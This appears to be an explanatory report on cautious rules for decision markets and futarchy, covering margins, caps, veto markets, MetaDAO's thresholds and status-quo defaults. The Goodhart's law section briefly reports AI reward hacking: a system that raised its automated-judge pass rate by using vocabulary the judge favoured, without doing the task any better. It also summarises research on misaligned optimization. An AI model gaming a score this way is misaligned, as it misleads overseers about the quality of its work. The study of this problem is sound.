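# Cautious adoption rules for decision markets: status-quo defaults, margins, caps and reversibility

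## How a decision market approves a policy

A decision market is a pair of betting markets that forecast the same outcome, one assuming that a government or organisation adopts a proposed policy and the other assuming that it does not. Whoever runs the markets compares the two forecasts and adopts the policy if the outcome looks better with it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a form of government based on decision markets, which he called futarchy. Elected representatives would define a formal measure of national welfare, perhaps gross domestic product (GDP) with additions for health, leisure and the environment, and speculators' trades would determine which policies became law.

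Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, bases the case for futarchy on three assumptions: that democracies fail mainly because they do not gather available information, that speculative markets gather it better than any other general institution, and that people can tell after the fact whether a nation is rich and happy or poor and miserable. No country has tried futarchy, though some blockchain-based organisations now use a version of it to make decisions.

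Even a good market makes mistakes, and every welfare measure leaves out something people care about. Cautious adoption rules respond to both problems by making the system slower to act on a favourable forecast. For instance, they may require a large predicted gain or limit how much one policy can change. They also block or delay some good policies.

### A trade that may not count

Suppose a city's official welfare index now stands at 100, and a contract pays its holder one dollar for every point on the index a year from now. Ana buys one contract from Ben for $101, and the trade stands only if the city adopts a proposed congestion charge. If the city adopts the charge and the index is at 103 a year later, Ana collects $103, so she gains $2 and Ben loses $2. If the city rejects the charge, Ana gets her $101 back and Ben gets the contract back, whatever the index is by then.

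A trade of this kind is a called-off bet, and the price at which people make it is a conditional price. To see what the price means, let p be Ana's estimate of the chance that the city adopts the charge, and E(W | N) the welfare W that Ana expects under the new policy N. Then

expected profit = p × (E(W | N) − 101) + (1 − p) × 0.

Ana expects to profit from buying if she thinks the index will exceed 101 points with the charge, and anyone who thinks it will be lower expects to profit from selling. The chance of adoption changes only the size of the expected profit. Their trades push the price toward the traders' common estimate of the index with the charge in place. A second market, in which trades stand only if the city rejects the charge, gives E(W | Q), the estimate under the status quo Q. If the price in that market settles at $100.40, traders expect the charge to add 0.6 points.

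An ordinary prediction market shows how a decision would affect an outcome only when news happens to change the chance of that decision. In July 2026, a scandal raised the market's chance that a Democratic candidate in Maine would quit the race from 9% to 96% in a day, and the chance of a Democratic win rose from 54% to 63%. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* divided the 9-point rise by 0.87, the increase in the chance of quitting, and concluded that keeping the candidate lowered the party's chance of winning by about 10 points. This estimate is valid only if the scandal did not affect the party's prospects in some other way. Even before the scandal, two markets with refunds would have directly shown the party's chance of winning if the candidate stayed and if the candidate quit.

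Conditional prices can reflect what a decision would reveal as well as what it would cause, a problem called decision selection bias. In Hanson's example, a company's board knows more than the traders do, so its decision to keep or dismiss the chief executive also reveals information about the company. Hanson proposes letting informed insiders trade or letting the prices determine the decision directly, in either case within a short window fixed in advance.

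### What counts as "clearly" better

Ethereum (2014), the blockchain project, gives the example of a government deciding whether to bail out the banks. Two tokens each pay a dollar per trillion dollars of GDP in ten years, one if the government approves the bailout and the other if it does not. Over two weeks, the "yes" token averages $24.94 and the "no" token $26. Traders therefore expect the bailout to reduce annual GDP by about $1.06 trillion, and a rule that simply compares the two prices would reject it.

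Under Hanson's basic rule, a policy becomes law when markets "clearly" estimate that it would raise expected national welfare. The word "clearly", which also appears in Hanson's short manifesto *Futarchy*, matters when the gap between the estimates with and without the policy is narrow. Prices fluctuate depending on who happens to trade when, so Hanson wanted the estimate with the policy to stay higher for a substantial period before the policy is adopted. If a market fails to form, existing policy continues. A thin market, with few traders and jumpy prices, is more dangerous because it might seem to favour a bad proposal by chance. Hanson gives this as a reason for a conservative test, but doubts that a market with power over important policy could stay thin for long, since anyone trying to sway it would have to trade and would attract others to trade against them.

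How conservative depends on the setting. For a company whose charter lets markets dismiss the chief executive, Hanson suggests that the share price without the executive is clearly higher if the best offer to buy in that market exceeds the best offer to sell in the other for 90% of the last week of a quarter. The illustrative settings for a national government are stricter:

- Anyone may propose a policy for a fee of $100,000, which the proposer gets back ten times over if the policy passes.
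- The price difference must be at least twice both markets' bid-ask spreads, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. (A bid-ask spread is the distance between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell.)
- A second market can veto the policy on the basis of the welfare definition that will apply one year later.

These figures come from the October 2007 text, but at least the fee predates it. Gelman (2005) objected in *Questions about Futarchy* that the fee would shut many people out. The journal version, Hanson (2013), *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, has the same abstract as the 2007 text.

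The fee discourages proposals that are unlikely to pass. A proposer who cares only about the money pays $100,000 for a chance at $1 million, and breaks even if one proposal in ten passes. Hanson proposes the fee because conditional prices don't reflect the burden of considering a proposal. By the time traders compare outcomes with and without the policy, everyone whose interests it might threaten has already had to study it.

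Suppose the best offers in the market for adopting the congestion charge are $101.00 to buy and $101.20 to sell, and in the market for rejecting it $100.30 and $100.60. The spreads are $0.20 and $0.30, so the price test requires the adoption price to exceed the rejection price by at least $0.60, twice the wider spread. Measured from the midpoints, the difference is $0.65, and the charge passes if that difference holds on average in both weeks. If heavy trading narrowed both spreads to one cent, a difference of two cents would be enough. Hanson's test sensibly adjusts to how noisy the trading is, but it sets no minimum for a policy's expected benefit.

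Small proposals are hard to approve when market prices must clearly show a benefit to national welfare. A single stadium, for example, would have too small an effect to show up clearly in prices. Hanson suggests proposing a general policy for all stadium decisions, under which the nation builds any stadium that market prices indicate would raise regional welfare or make a profit. The combined effect of many stadiums can be large enough for the policy to be approved.

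### The veto market and the nested regimes

The veto guards against what Hanson calls a bug in the welfare measure, an unintended result of oversimplifying people's values. Suppose the official index counts farm output but not river quality, and a proposed subsidy would raise output through heavy use of fertiliser. Markets that settle on today's index would approve the subsidy. Traders who expect legislators to add river quality within the year can bet in another market, which settles on the index as legislators will have defined it by then. If prices in that market clearly show lower welfare with the subsidy than without it, the veto blocks the subsidy.

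The year in "one-year veto delay" refers only to the date of the definition, not to a waiting period. Both markets trade at the same time, and a policy that passes the first and is not vetoed becomes law immediately.

This protects against an omission only if legislators are about to correct it and traders expect the correction. It gives no added protection to values that nobody has yet thought to measure, or that no legislature will address within a year. Hanson also concedes that representatives with private knowledge of coming changes to the definition might gain power from it. Whatever the prices, a valid policy also may not violate constitutional guarantees or substantially and systematically influence how the nation defines or measures welfare.

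Hanson wanted the most basic rule to be very conservative, but he also wanted speculators to be able to use it to approve a new regime with easier terms. If the basic rule required a price difference to last a year, traders could spend a year approving a regime that required only a week. If a week later seemed too short, they could return to the basic rule and change the requirement to two weeks. They could cut a $10 million proposal fee to $10,000 in the same way if they expected the extra proposals to raise welfare on average. They could also change the length of the veto delay. Hanson concludes that quite different starting rules might lead to nearly the same practice.

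Using decision markets to decide whether to loosen the adoption rules is attractive to anyone who worries mainly about noisy prices, because the markets can reveal how much delay is worthwhile. It is less reassuring to someone who distrusts the official index, because speculators would judge the looser rules by their effect on that same index, and the forecast gain would leave out anything the index omits.

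### MetaDAO's rule

MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, has run decision markets since November 2023. Its clients are mostly crypto projects, each with a treasury and a tradable token. MetaDAO uses the price of that token to measure welfare, so it doesn't use an elected body or an index, and traders learn the result as soon as the market reprices.

The platform gets the effect of a called-off bet by splitting assets. A trader deposits 100 USDC, tokens worth about a dollar each, and receives 100 "pass" dollars and 100 "fail" dollars. Pass dollars buy the project's token in the pass market, and fail dollars buy it in the fail market. When trading ends, holders can convert the winning side's tokens back into real ones, and the losing side's become worthless (Reith and Slusallek 2024, *Security Peer Review*). So if the trader spends all 100 pass dollars and the proposal fails, the tokens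 they bought are worthless, but they can convert their 100 unspent fail dollars back into 100 USDC.

Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* explains why the comparison has to be between the pass and fail prices, using an example in which the ordinary token trades at $1,000, the pass price is $1,100 and the fail price is $900. The ordinary price already reflects how likely traders think approval is. At even odds it is $1,000, halfway between the other two, and it rises toward $1,100 as approval becomes more certain. A rule that compared the pass price with the ordinary price would therefore show no gain for proposals that everyone expected to pass.

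MetaDAO uses a time-weighted average price instead of the closing price, so each price counts for as long as it lasted. If the pass price stands at $100 for 71 hours and someone drives it to $200 for the last hour of a three-day market, the average is $101.39. The software also limits how far the average can move at each update. Delphi Digital criticizes the equal weighting of the first and last days because most people trade late, so early trades made while few are watching strongly affect the average. Reith and Slusallek found that the average also kept updating after the official close until someone settled the proposal. A late price move could therefore, in theory, flip the result, a risk MetaDAO accepted at the time.

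An early FAQ from MetaDAO set the required gap at 5% over five days, and it later fell to 3% over three days. By December 2026, according to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO*, the threshold depended on who made the proposal. A proposal from outside the project's team needs a pass price at least 3% above the fail price, while a team proposal passes unless the pass price is more than 3% below the fail price. If the fail price is $1.00, an outside proposal needs a pass price of at least $1.03, and a team proposal needs at least $0.97. A team proposal can therefore pass even if traders expect it to do slight harm. MetaDAO is still adjusting these numbers, and each project can choose its own.

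Fixed percentages have the same problem with small decisions that Hanson saw. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a project that wants a new mascot, which no trader would expect to move the token price. Instead of Hanson's fee, MetaDAO asks supporters to stake tokens on a proposal before it goes live. The default requirement is between 200,000 and 1.5 million tokens, with no penalty if the proposal fails. Blockworks' *MetaDAO*, a 2026 disclosure filing, also lists a wallet jointly controlled by several keyholders who can remove or cancel proposals, so the markets' decision is not necessarily final.

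According to MetaDAO's documentation, its markets have decided 96 proposals for 14 organisations, which is enough to show that the mechanism operates in practice. It is much harder to tell whether the decisions were good, because nobody can see what the token would have been worth if the decision had gone the other way. A decision market approved hiring Hanson, who has been a paid adviser to the platform since February 2025.

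### Five cautious rules and a numerical model

Five rules would make a decision market more cautious than one that only compares prices. A status-quo default keeps existing policy in force unless a proposal meets the test for change. An adoption margin sets how much the forecast with the policy must exceed the forecast without it. A step-size cap limits how far any one policy may move society from a stated baseline. A reversibility preference favours policies that a later government could easily undo. A lottery picks at random among proposals that score well instead of always taking the top one.

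Hanson's design contains the default and a form of the margin. It has no cap or random draw, and it allows any rate of change because Hanson expects speculators to include the harm from disruption in their forecasts. However, one of its examples, a measure for guiding a central bank, penalises change by subtracting the size of each change in the bank's policy settings. Hanson also expects markets to support undoing a mistake as soon as speculators recognise it, which helps most where undoing it is easy.

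We can compare the rules with a simple model in which the official index stands at 100. The true effects of proposals on the index follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point, so half of all proposals would lower the index. The gap between the two conditional prices equals the true effect plus a market error, which is independent of the effect and has the same mean and standard deviation.

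If the government adopts every proposal with a positive gap, half of all proposals pass. A quarter of those lower the index and the rest raise it, for an average gain of 0.56 points. Hanson's price test improves on this only slightly when trading is active. With spreads of 0.2 points in both markets, the required gap is 0.4 points, and a proposal that just meets it still has a 39% chance of lowering the index. This is because the spread measures what it costs to buy and sell at once, and the forecast error can be much larger.

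The model treats the price gap as an unadjusted estimate of the policy's gain. Traders who knew both standard deviations would expect half of any such gap to be error, and would trade until the gap shrank to the gain they expected. A margin is less useful in a market where traders already make this correction.

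## Why strong optimization of an incomplete measure can do harm

Better information and more trading reduce traders' errors about how a policy will affect the official index, and an adoption margin gives some protection against the errors that remain. But a decision market can also approve a harmful policy when its forecast is exactly right, because the index leaves out something people care about. If the index includes crops but not river quality, a trader who knows that a fertiliser subsidy will ruin the rivers still profits by bidding up the policy's market price. The price won't reflect what traders know about the rivers unless they expect legislators to add river quality to the index in time for the veto market.

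To keep the two errors apart, let m be a policy's true effect on the index and U its effect on omitted values, in the same units, as if one could say how many index points a clean river is worth. Then

total effect = m + U.

The market's forecast equals m plus a forecast error. Suppose for now that this error is zero. Among policies with the same m, the average total effect is m + E(U | m).

If the expected omitted value, E(U | m), is the same at every index score m, policies that score higher on the index are also better overall, on average. Society still loses something by ignoring U, but choosing higher-scoring policies does not add to the loss. Higher-scoring policies are also better on average if omitted value falls slowly as the score rises. If it falls by 0.3 points for each point gained on the index, society still gains 0.7 points. Strong selection becomes harmful where omitted value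 falls by more than one point for each additional index point.

That could easily happen with the fertiliser. Crops absorb most of the first few tonnes, but a growing share of the later tonnes runs off into the river. Suppose that for positive gains E(U | m) = −0.1m², so the expected total effect is m − 0.1m². This peaks at 2.5 when m = 5, and every further point on the index makes society worse off. At m = 10 the expected net gain is zero, and a policy that raises the index by 12 points does 2.4 points of expected net harm.

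### A margin and a cap applied to the same proposals

Suppose the proposals' index gains are spread evenly between 0 and 12 points, and the market still forecasts each gain exactly. The rules then perform as follows.

| Rule | Gains adopted | Share that do net harm | Average total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt every predicted gain | 0 to 12 | 17% | 1.20 |
| Margin of 3 | 3 to 12 | 22% | 1.20 |
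| Margin of 8 | 8 to 12 | 50% | −0.13 |
| Cap of 7 | 0 to 7 | 0% | 1.87 |
| Margin of 3 and cap of 7 | 3 to 7 | 0% | 2.37 |

A margin on its own removes only proposals from the safe end, so all the dangerous ones remain and make up a larger share of what is left. Even with a seemingly very cautious margin of 8, adopted policies do harm on average.

The margin protects against forecast error. Suppose that forecasts miss by a standard deviation of 1 point and that true effects are spread evenly on both sides of zero. A proposal with a predicted gain of 1 point then has a 16% chance of lowering the index, while one with a predicted gain of 3 points has a chance of about 0.1%. The cap protects against harms that the index omits and that grow as policies get bigger.

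The cap also blocks proposals with gains between 7 and 10, which would have done some good. Choosing 7 also requires some knowledge of how U behaves, and the index does not record U. If the true penalty were 0.05m², the best proposals would have gains of 10, and a cap of 7 would block them. The example also uses the index gain as a stand-in for the size of a policy change, although a policy can transform a society and barely move the index.

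### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities in 1997, gave the better-known version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Hanson mentions the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded for the tons of nails it produced, so it made a few enormous ones.

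AI researchers call the same problem reward hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system whose revised instructions raised its pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised instructions used vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this happens because an evaluator compresses many features of an outcome into one score, so very different outcomes can get the same score. On their account, optimization then finds the outcomes that reach a high score most easily, often by neglecting whatever the score left out. In a decision market, two policies that each raise the index by 8 points rank equally, even if one of them ruins the rivers.

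Mild optimization is the AI safety goal of building systems that do a task well enough without pushing their objective to an extreme. Attempts at this include quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set of options, and penalties for a system's impact on the world. Margins do little to achieve this goal because they select the highest scores, but caps and lotteries come closer.

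### Why omitted values might get worse faster

The curve in the fertiliser example is an assumption, but scarcity gives some reason to expect one like it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) gave an early proof in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Resources are fixed, so getting more of one attribute eventually requires accepting less of another. The person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until its score on that goal is as high as possible, or rises without limit. The person's true utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the goal mentions.

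This requires two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a compact set.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low before it reaches its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, so the best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximizes only ad revenue plus engagement quality ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. If it starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, true utility rises for a while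 and then drops below its starting level. They found the same pattern for every pair of attributes they could put in the goal.

The theorem is less alarming for decision markets than for robots. It assumes a fixed set of possible states, but some of the best policies, such as a vaccination programme, expand the set of states a society can reach. It also describes an optimizer that never stops, and a government that adopts one moderate policy optimizes far less than that.

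### How rare errors defeat a high margin

A high margin can also fail without any trade-off between attributes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a score as the sum of true value and error, and examines how the options scoring above a threshold change as it rises. In this report's notation, the score is m, the true value is m + U and the error is −U.

Whether selecting options with very high measured scores also selects for true value depends on how quickly the probability of extreme errors shrinks. An error is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The following results assume that error and true value are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (the result needs a slightly stronger condition) and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the options selected at very high thresholds are on average no better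 than the full set of options. If the probability of extreme errors shrinks faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Suppose the true value of proposals follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. The index measures it correctly, except that one proposal in a thousand exploits a loophole that adds 50 points to the index and nothing to true value. The average true value of adopted proposals is 2.27 with a margin of 2, 1.89 with a margin of 3, and 0.13 with a margin of 4. At a margin of 4, 97% of adopted proposals exploit the loophole, because so few others are worth more than 4 points. Over this range, this single spike in errors has a similar effect to a heavy tail, though it is not formally one. A cap of 7 would exclude practically all the proposals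 that exploit the loophole.

U can depend on m even when error and true value are independent. If both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, half of any index gain is error on average, so E(U | m) = −m/2. Selecting for a higher index then still raises true value, but on average by only half the index gain. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, nearly all of a very large index gain is error.

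Independence guarantees that selecting on the index is never worse, on average, than adopting proposals at random. But if the average proposal would do harm, policies that pass a high threshold could still be worse than the status quo.

Kwa and colleagues think that error and true value are not independent in practice, and they show that the weaker assumption that error averages zero at every level of true value is not enough. In their counterexample, which meets this assumption, true value follows a bell curve, and the score is exactly right for very good and very bad options but noisy for mediocre ones. When the selection threshold is high enough, almost all the selected options are mediocre ones with large positive errors.

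Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, which learn from preference judgments to score a language model's output. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Yet in earlier experiments with small reward models, strong optimization had lowered true quality. They think the likely explanation is that error and quality are related. If so, strong selection on an index could be unsafe even if the index rarely makes enormous mistakes.

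### How much restraint helps

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about true values a designer would need to write an index good enough to make restraint unnecessary. For an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed objective, the minimum is D/p bits. Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance, between the required level of performance and, roughly, the level an agent would reach by skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal.

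If the required level is 0.5, the arbitrary-goal level is 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes. That is a small amount of data, far less than Marklund and colleagues have in mind. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

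The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. Under this assumption, knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict the value of a similar one. An extension allows perfect generalization within groups of outcomes but none between groups. Human values are more regular than that. If people want clean rivers in one county, they probably want them in the next. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how long a national welfare index would have to be.

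Marklund and colleagues prove a result, which they call Goldilocks' law, that is more useful for decision markets. They model restraint as a penalty for moving away from the policies an agent would choose with no information. For any limit on information above zero, some objective within that limit, pursued with some positive strength, does better on average than having no information. The proof assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the policies that look equally good without information actually differ. It shows that a good combination of objective and strength exists, but a government cannot use it to work out how hard to optimize a particular index. Restraint also limits how much good the system can do.

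Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two kinds of restraint that can work. The first is for the robot to leave every attribute omitted from its goal unchanged. With a suitable goal, every gain in score is then a real gain, but this is hard to arrange because nobody has a full list of what the goal omits. The second, taking small steps, is more practical. If the goal covers the attributes on which resources currently do the most good, and the robot never wastes resources, then under some smoothness conditions any gain in score close enough to the starting point is a real gain. The person can revise the goal and allow another step, provided the robot does not change the world faster than people can react.

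This is good theoretical support for a step-size cap, but it depends on revising the index between steps and on the robot not being wasteful. If the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score, no step is safe, and switching it off at once gives the best guarantee.

Restraint does not help if the index is wrong about small, ordinary changes. Wahi shows this with an exact calculation on five possible outputs, whose true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. An unaided system produces them with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, so its average true reward is 0.3085. One way to optimize is to draw several outputs and keep the one with the highest score.

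Wahi's first scoring rule overrates the two rarest outputs. The average true reward peaks at about 0.680 with eight draws, then falls to about 0.29 with a hundred, which is below the starting level, and approaches 0.1 with many more. When Wahi instead shifts the probabilities gradually toward higher scores, true reward climbs to about 0.666 before falling to 0.398.

The second scoring rule gives too high a score to the most common output, which is worthless. With just two draws, the average true reward falls to about 0.18, and it keeps falling as the draws increase. Even a method that can change the probabilities only in a limited way ends with a true reward of about 0.042. Adding the same constant to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. Wahi chose these numbers for illustration, so they aren't evidence of how often each pattern occurs. But a step-size cap suits an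 index whose omissions matter most for unusual policies, and gives much less protection if the index is wrong about everyday ones.

### Hanson's concession

Hanson concedes that futarchy would magnify measurement errors. Speculators favour any policy that raises measured welfare, whether it does so by raising real welfare or by widening the gap between measured and real welfare. The easier it is for policies to shift that gap in a consistent direction, the more harm a crude measure could do.

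Hanson replies that businesses face the same problem when they set incentives for chief executives and salespeople, and often manage it. Any method that lets crude welfare measures influence policy also risks increasing the error, as when an economist recommends policies because they seem to raise GDP.

That is a fair answer to someone who wants to replace decision markets with GDP regressions, but a less convincing defence of automatic adoption. A minister who reads the regression can also notice the dead fish and may reject the policy. Ministers make many mistakes too, so their discretion might be worse overall, but it does make policy less strongly optimized for any single measure.

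Hanson also considers the teacher who is paid for test scores and neglects everything the tests miss. He thinks speculators are different because they are roughly neutral about risk and their estimates involve no hidden effort of the relevant kind. Representatives can therefore include every important factor in the index, even if the available measures are noisy. For example, independent commissions could rank the beauty and comfort of city centres around the world. This would reduce many omissions, though it cannot help with values that nobody has thought to list.

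### Who does the searching

Training pushes an AI system to produce whatever scores well, but in a decision market, proposers search for policies and traders only score them. Wahi's repeated draws work the same way, because the scoring rule can only choose among the outputs the system produces. Even excellent traders cannot optimize very hard if they see only ten unimaginative proposals. The danger grows with the number of proposals and with the effort people put into finding ones that score well.

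Futarchy is in some ways a weaker optimizer than an AI that maximizes a reward. Hanson's rule adopts every proposal that passes the test, so it picks out the highest scorer only when proposals compete. Many proposers would just want a particular road or tax cut. The $100,000 proposal fee in Hanson's illustrative rules also makes it expensive to submit hundreds of speculative proposals in search of a loophole.

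However, the same rules pay a successful proposer $1 million, whatever the policy does to values the index omits. The proposer therefore resembles the teacher in Hanson's comparison more than the trader does. Proposers do put in effort that nobody sees, and they can use it to look for policies that the index overrates.

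## Keeping the status quo as the default

A status-quo default, which keeps existing policy unless a proposal passes the test for change, is a weak rule on its own. If a proposal needs only a higher forecast than existing policy to pass, the default matters when the two forecasts are equal or when too few people trade to produce a forecast. It matters more when combined with an adoption margin, because a proposal can then have a higher forecast than existing policy and still fail.

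"Status quo" can refer to what the government falls back on after rejecting a proposal or to what traders compare the proposal with, and the two can differ.

### Three meanings of "status quo"

"Status quo" can mean the law as written, the present state of the world, or what would happen without new policy. Suppose a country exempts the first $20,000 of income from tax and takes 20% of the rest. A worker who earns $25,000 pays $1,000, or 4% of income. Prices and wages then rise by 3% a year for ten years, so the same job pays about $33,600. The country's legislators usually raise the threshold each year by half the rate of inflation, though no law requires it.

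| What stays the same | Threshold after ten years | Worker's tax | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law as written | $20,000 | $2,720 | 8.1% |
| The present state (the tax share) | $26,900 | $1,340 | 4.0% |
| The usual course of events | $23,200 | $2,080 | 6.2% |

If legislators don't change the law, the worker's tax share doubles without anyone voting for a tax rise. To keep the share at 4%, they have to change the law every year.

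Hanson's rule combines two of these meanings. After a rejection, the law as written stays in force, but traders forecasting welfare without the policy will take the legislators' habit into account. The rule compares the two forecasts with each other rather than with present welfare. If the index stands at 100 and traders expect 97 without the policy and 98 with it, the policy passes, even though they expect the country to be worse off than it is now. AI researchers face a similar choice of baseline when they penalise a system for changing the world.

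### Knowledge that nobody has listed

Conservatives rely on experience and accuse their rivals of exaggerating the power of theoretical reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism*. Edmund Burke, writing against the French Revolution in 1790, thought that each person's stock of reason was small and that people did better to draw on what generations had accumulated. The economist Friedrich Hayek later suggested that customs could come to contain such knowledge because groups with useful rules tended to prosper, even if no member could say what the rules were for.

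The argument for a status-quo default in decision markets is that people have had many chances to change an old policy and have probably removed the features they could not stand. Its effects on values the index omits are therefore likely to be tolerable. A new policy has no such record, and its proposer may have picked it because the index overrates it. If both have the same forecast, the old one is probably better overall.

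Hayek can be cited in support of the default, but he also argued that prices gather knowledge scattered among many people, which is much of the case for decision markets. A farmer who knows that an old drainage rule prevents floods can bet against its repeal. The default adds most where no bet rewards what people know, for example if the rule also protects a river whose condition the index doesn't measure.

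Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned a similar idea into an algorithm. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. Alice has been moving around the room and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she cares about it. Suppose an indifferent person has a 10% chance of breaking the vase at each crossing, and a careful person never breaks it. Starting from even odds, an intact vase after one crossing raises the probability that Alice cares to 53%. After thirty crossings, the probability is 96%. By the same reasoning, a law that legislators have kept through thirty reviews has more in its favour than one they have kept through a single review.

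The algorithm considers the past actions that could have led to the present state and finds the preferences that make this state most likely. A robot using the algorithm then weighs these preferences against its instructions. Shah and colleagues compared this robot with simpler ones in small simulated worlds. One simpler robot, which lost points for any change from the starting state, immediately broke a moving toy train because that kept the train where it was. In another test, where the train needed a new battery, the simpler robots let it run down because using up a battery counted as a side effect. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences replaced the battery. As with the tax threshold, people sometimes have to act to keep what they value.

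The simpler robots did better when a vase stood far from Alice's route but on the robot's own. Alice had never had a chance to break the vase, so the algorithm inferred almost nothing about it and its robot walked over it. The robot did avoid the vase when it was unsure where Alice had started. The failure is a point in favour of a plain default for unprecedented policies, which may cause harms that nobody could have caused before.

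Shah and colleagues assumed that the robot knew how its world worked and which features to consider. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced these assumptions with learned models and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state. Politics presents a different difficulty, because a country has millions of people with unequal power instead of one person. A law's survival suggests that people find it tolerable, but only if those it hurts could have changed it.

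### Keeping valuable things for their own sake

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias toward keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He argues that people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to them, and not only for the amount of value it contains. This reason for keeping things does not depend on hidden knowledge. Cohen also suggests that people should accept some things as given.

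Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, expresses the bias as a condition. A replacement y should displace an existing thing x only if

y − x > Δ(x),

where Δ(x) is the extra value x has as that particular thing. If an old market hall is worth 10 and its Δ is 2, a new hall worth 11.5 should not replace it, but one worth 13 should.

Bader objects that this protects mistakes. Suppose the city wrongly builds the hall worth 11.5, and that hall also acquires a Δ of 2. The hall worth 13 is only 1.5 better, which is less than Δ, so on this view the city should keep the hall it built by mistake. A status-quo default combined with a margin has the same effect, because a policy adopted in error becomes the next default.

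Bader also asks why existing bad things should not attract the opposite bias, toward getting rid of them. A society with that bias might repeatedly replace one bad thing with something slightly worse. Bader thinks it is more promising to say that existing things have a status people should respect than to say that they have extra value.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, offers a reason for favoring the status quo that is easier to measure. People become attached to the things in their lives, even fairly neutral ones, and severing an attachment hurts. An index that includes well-being could capture some of this pain, and traders would then take it into account. Including Cohen's particular value in an index seems much harder.

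### Is the preference for the status quo a bias?

People also favour the status quo when they have no good reason to. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a series of hypothetical decisions. In one, some students had inherited money and chose among investments. Others had inherited a portfolio already invested in one of them, and could switch at almost no cost. Across the questions, the pooled results were approximately

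share choosing an option as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share when no option was the status quo.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser's "Status Quo Bias in Decision Making" (1988) estimates that if two options would otherwise split the vote evenly, making one of them the status quo raises its share to 59%. With four equally popular options, its share rises from 25% to 38.5%.

Another question asked students to divide scarce water between a town and farmers. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if he had given it 300,000. Some of this may be reasonable, since an earlier official's choice could contain useful information, but that doesn't explain the result for the inherited portfolio. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication with two samples of just over 300 Americans, found strong support for the bias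 in three of four scenarios.

Traders earn money by forecasting the index, so they have an incentive to overcome any bias toward the status quo. The people who write the adoption rules lack that incentive and may choose a strong default because the present feels right.

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a test for status-quo bias. If someone thinks that raising the tax threshold would do harm and that lowering it would too, they should explain why the present threshold is better than the values on either side. Most values of a quantity are not local optima, so without an explanation we should suspect status-quo bias. A government could run part of this test by opening markets on both a rise and a cut. If both forecasts were below the forecast for no change, traders would be predicting that the present threshold was about right for the index, though not necessarily for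 values the index omits.

Bostrom and Ord illustrate their double reversal test with a hypothetical poison in the water supply that will slightly damage everyone's intelligence, and a safe gene therapy that can permanently offset the damage. Most people would use the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that these two judgments make a strong case for using the therapy even if there had never been any poison. The test relies on two meanings of "status quo": the current level of intelligence, and whatever happens if nobody intervenes.

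To try the same test on taxes, suppose inflation leads legislators to raise the threshold from $20,000 to $26,900, and prices later fall back to their original level. Someone who would then leave the threshold at $26,900 has a reason to support that figure today. Someone who would cut it back to $20,000 because the government needs the revenue has defended the present threshold and passes the test.

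Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is less decisive for large changes, and suggest that it may change fewer minds about economic policy than about human enhancement. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise, and that defenders of the status quo have another way to meet the burden of proof. The test is also hard to apply to proposals with no obvious opposite, such as abolishing a court.

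### Transition costs, expectations and injustice

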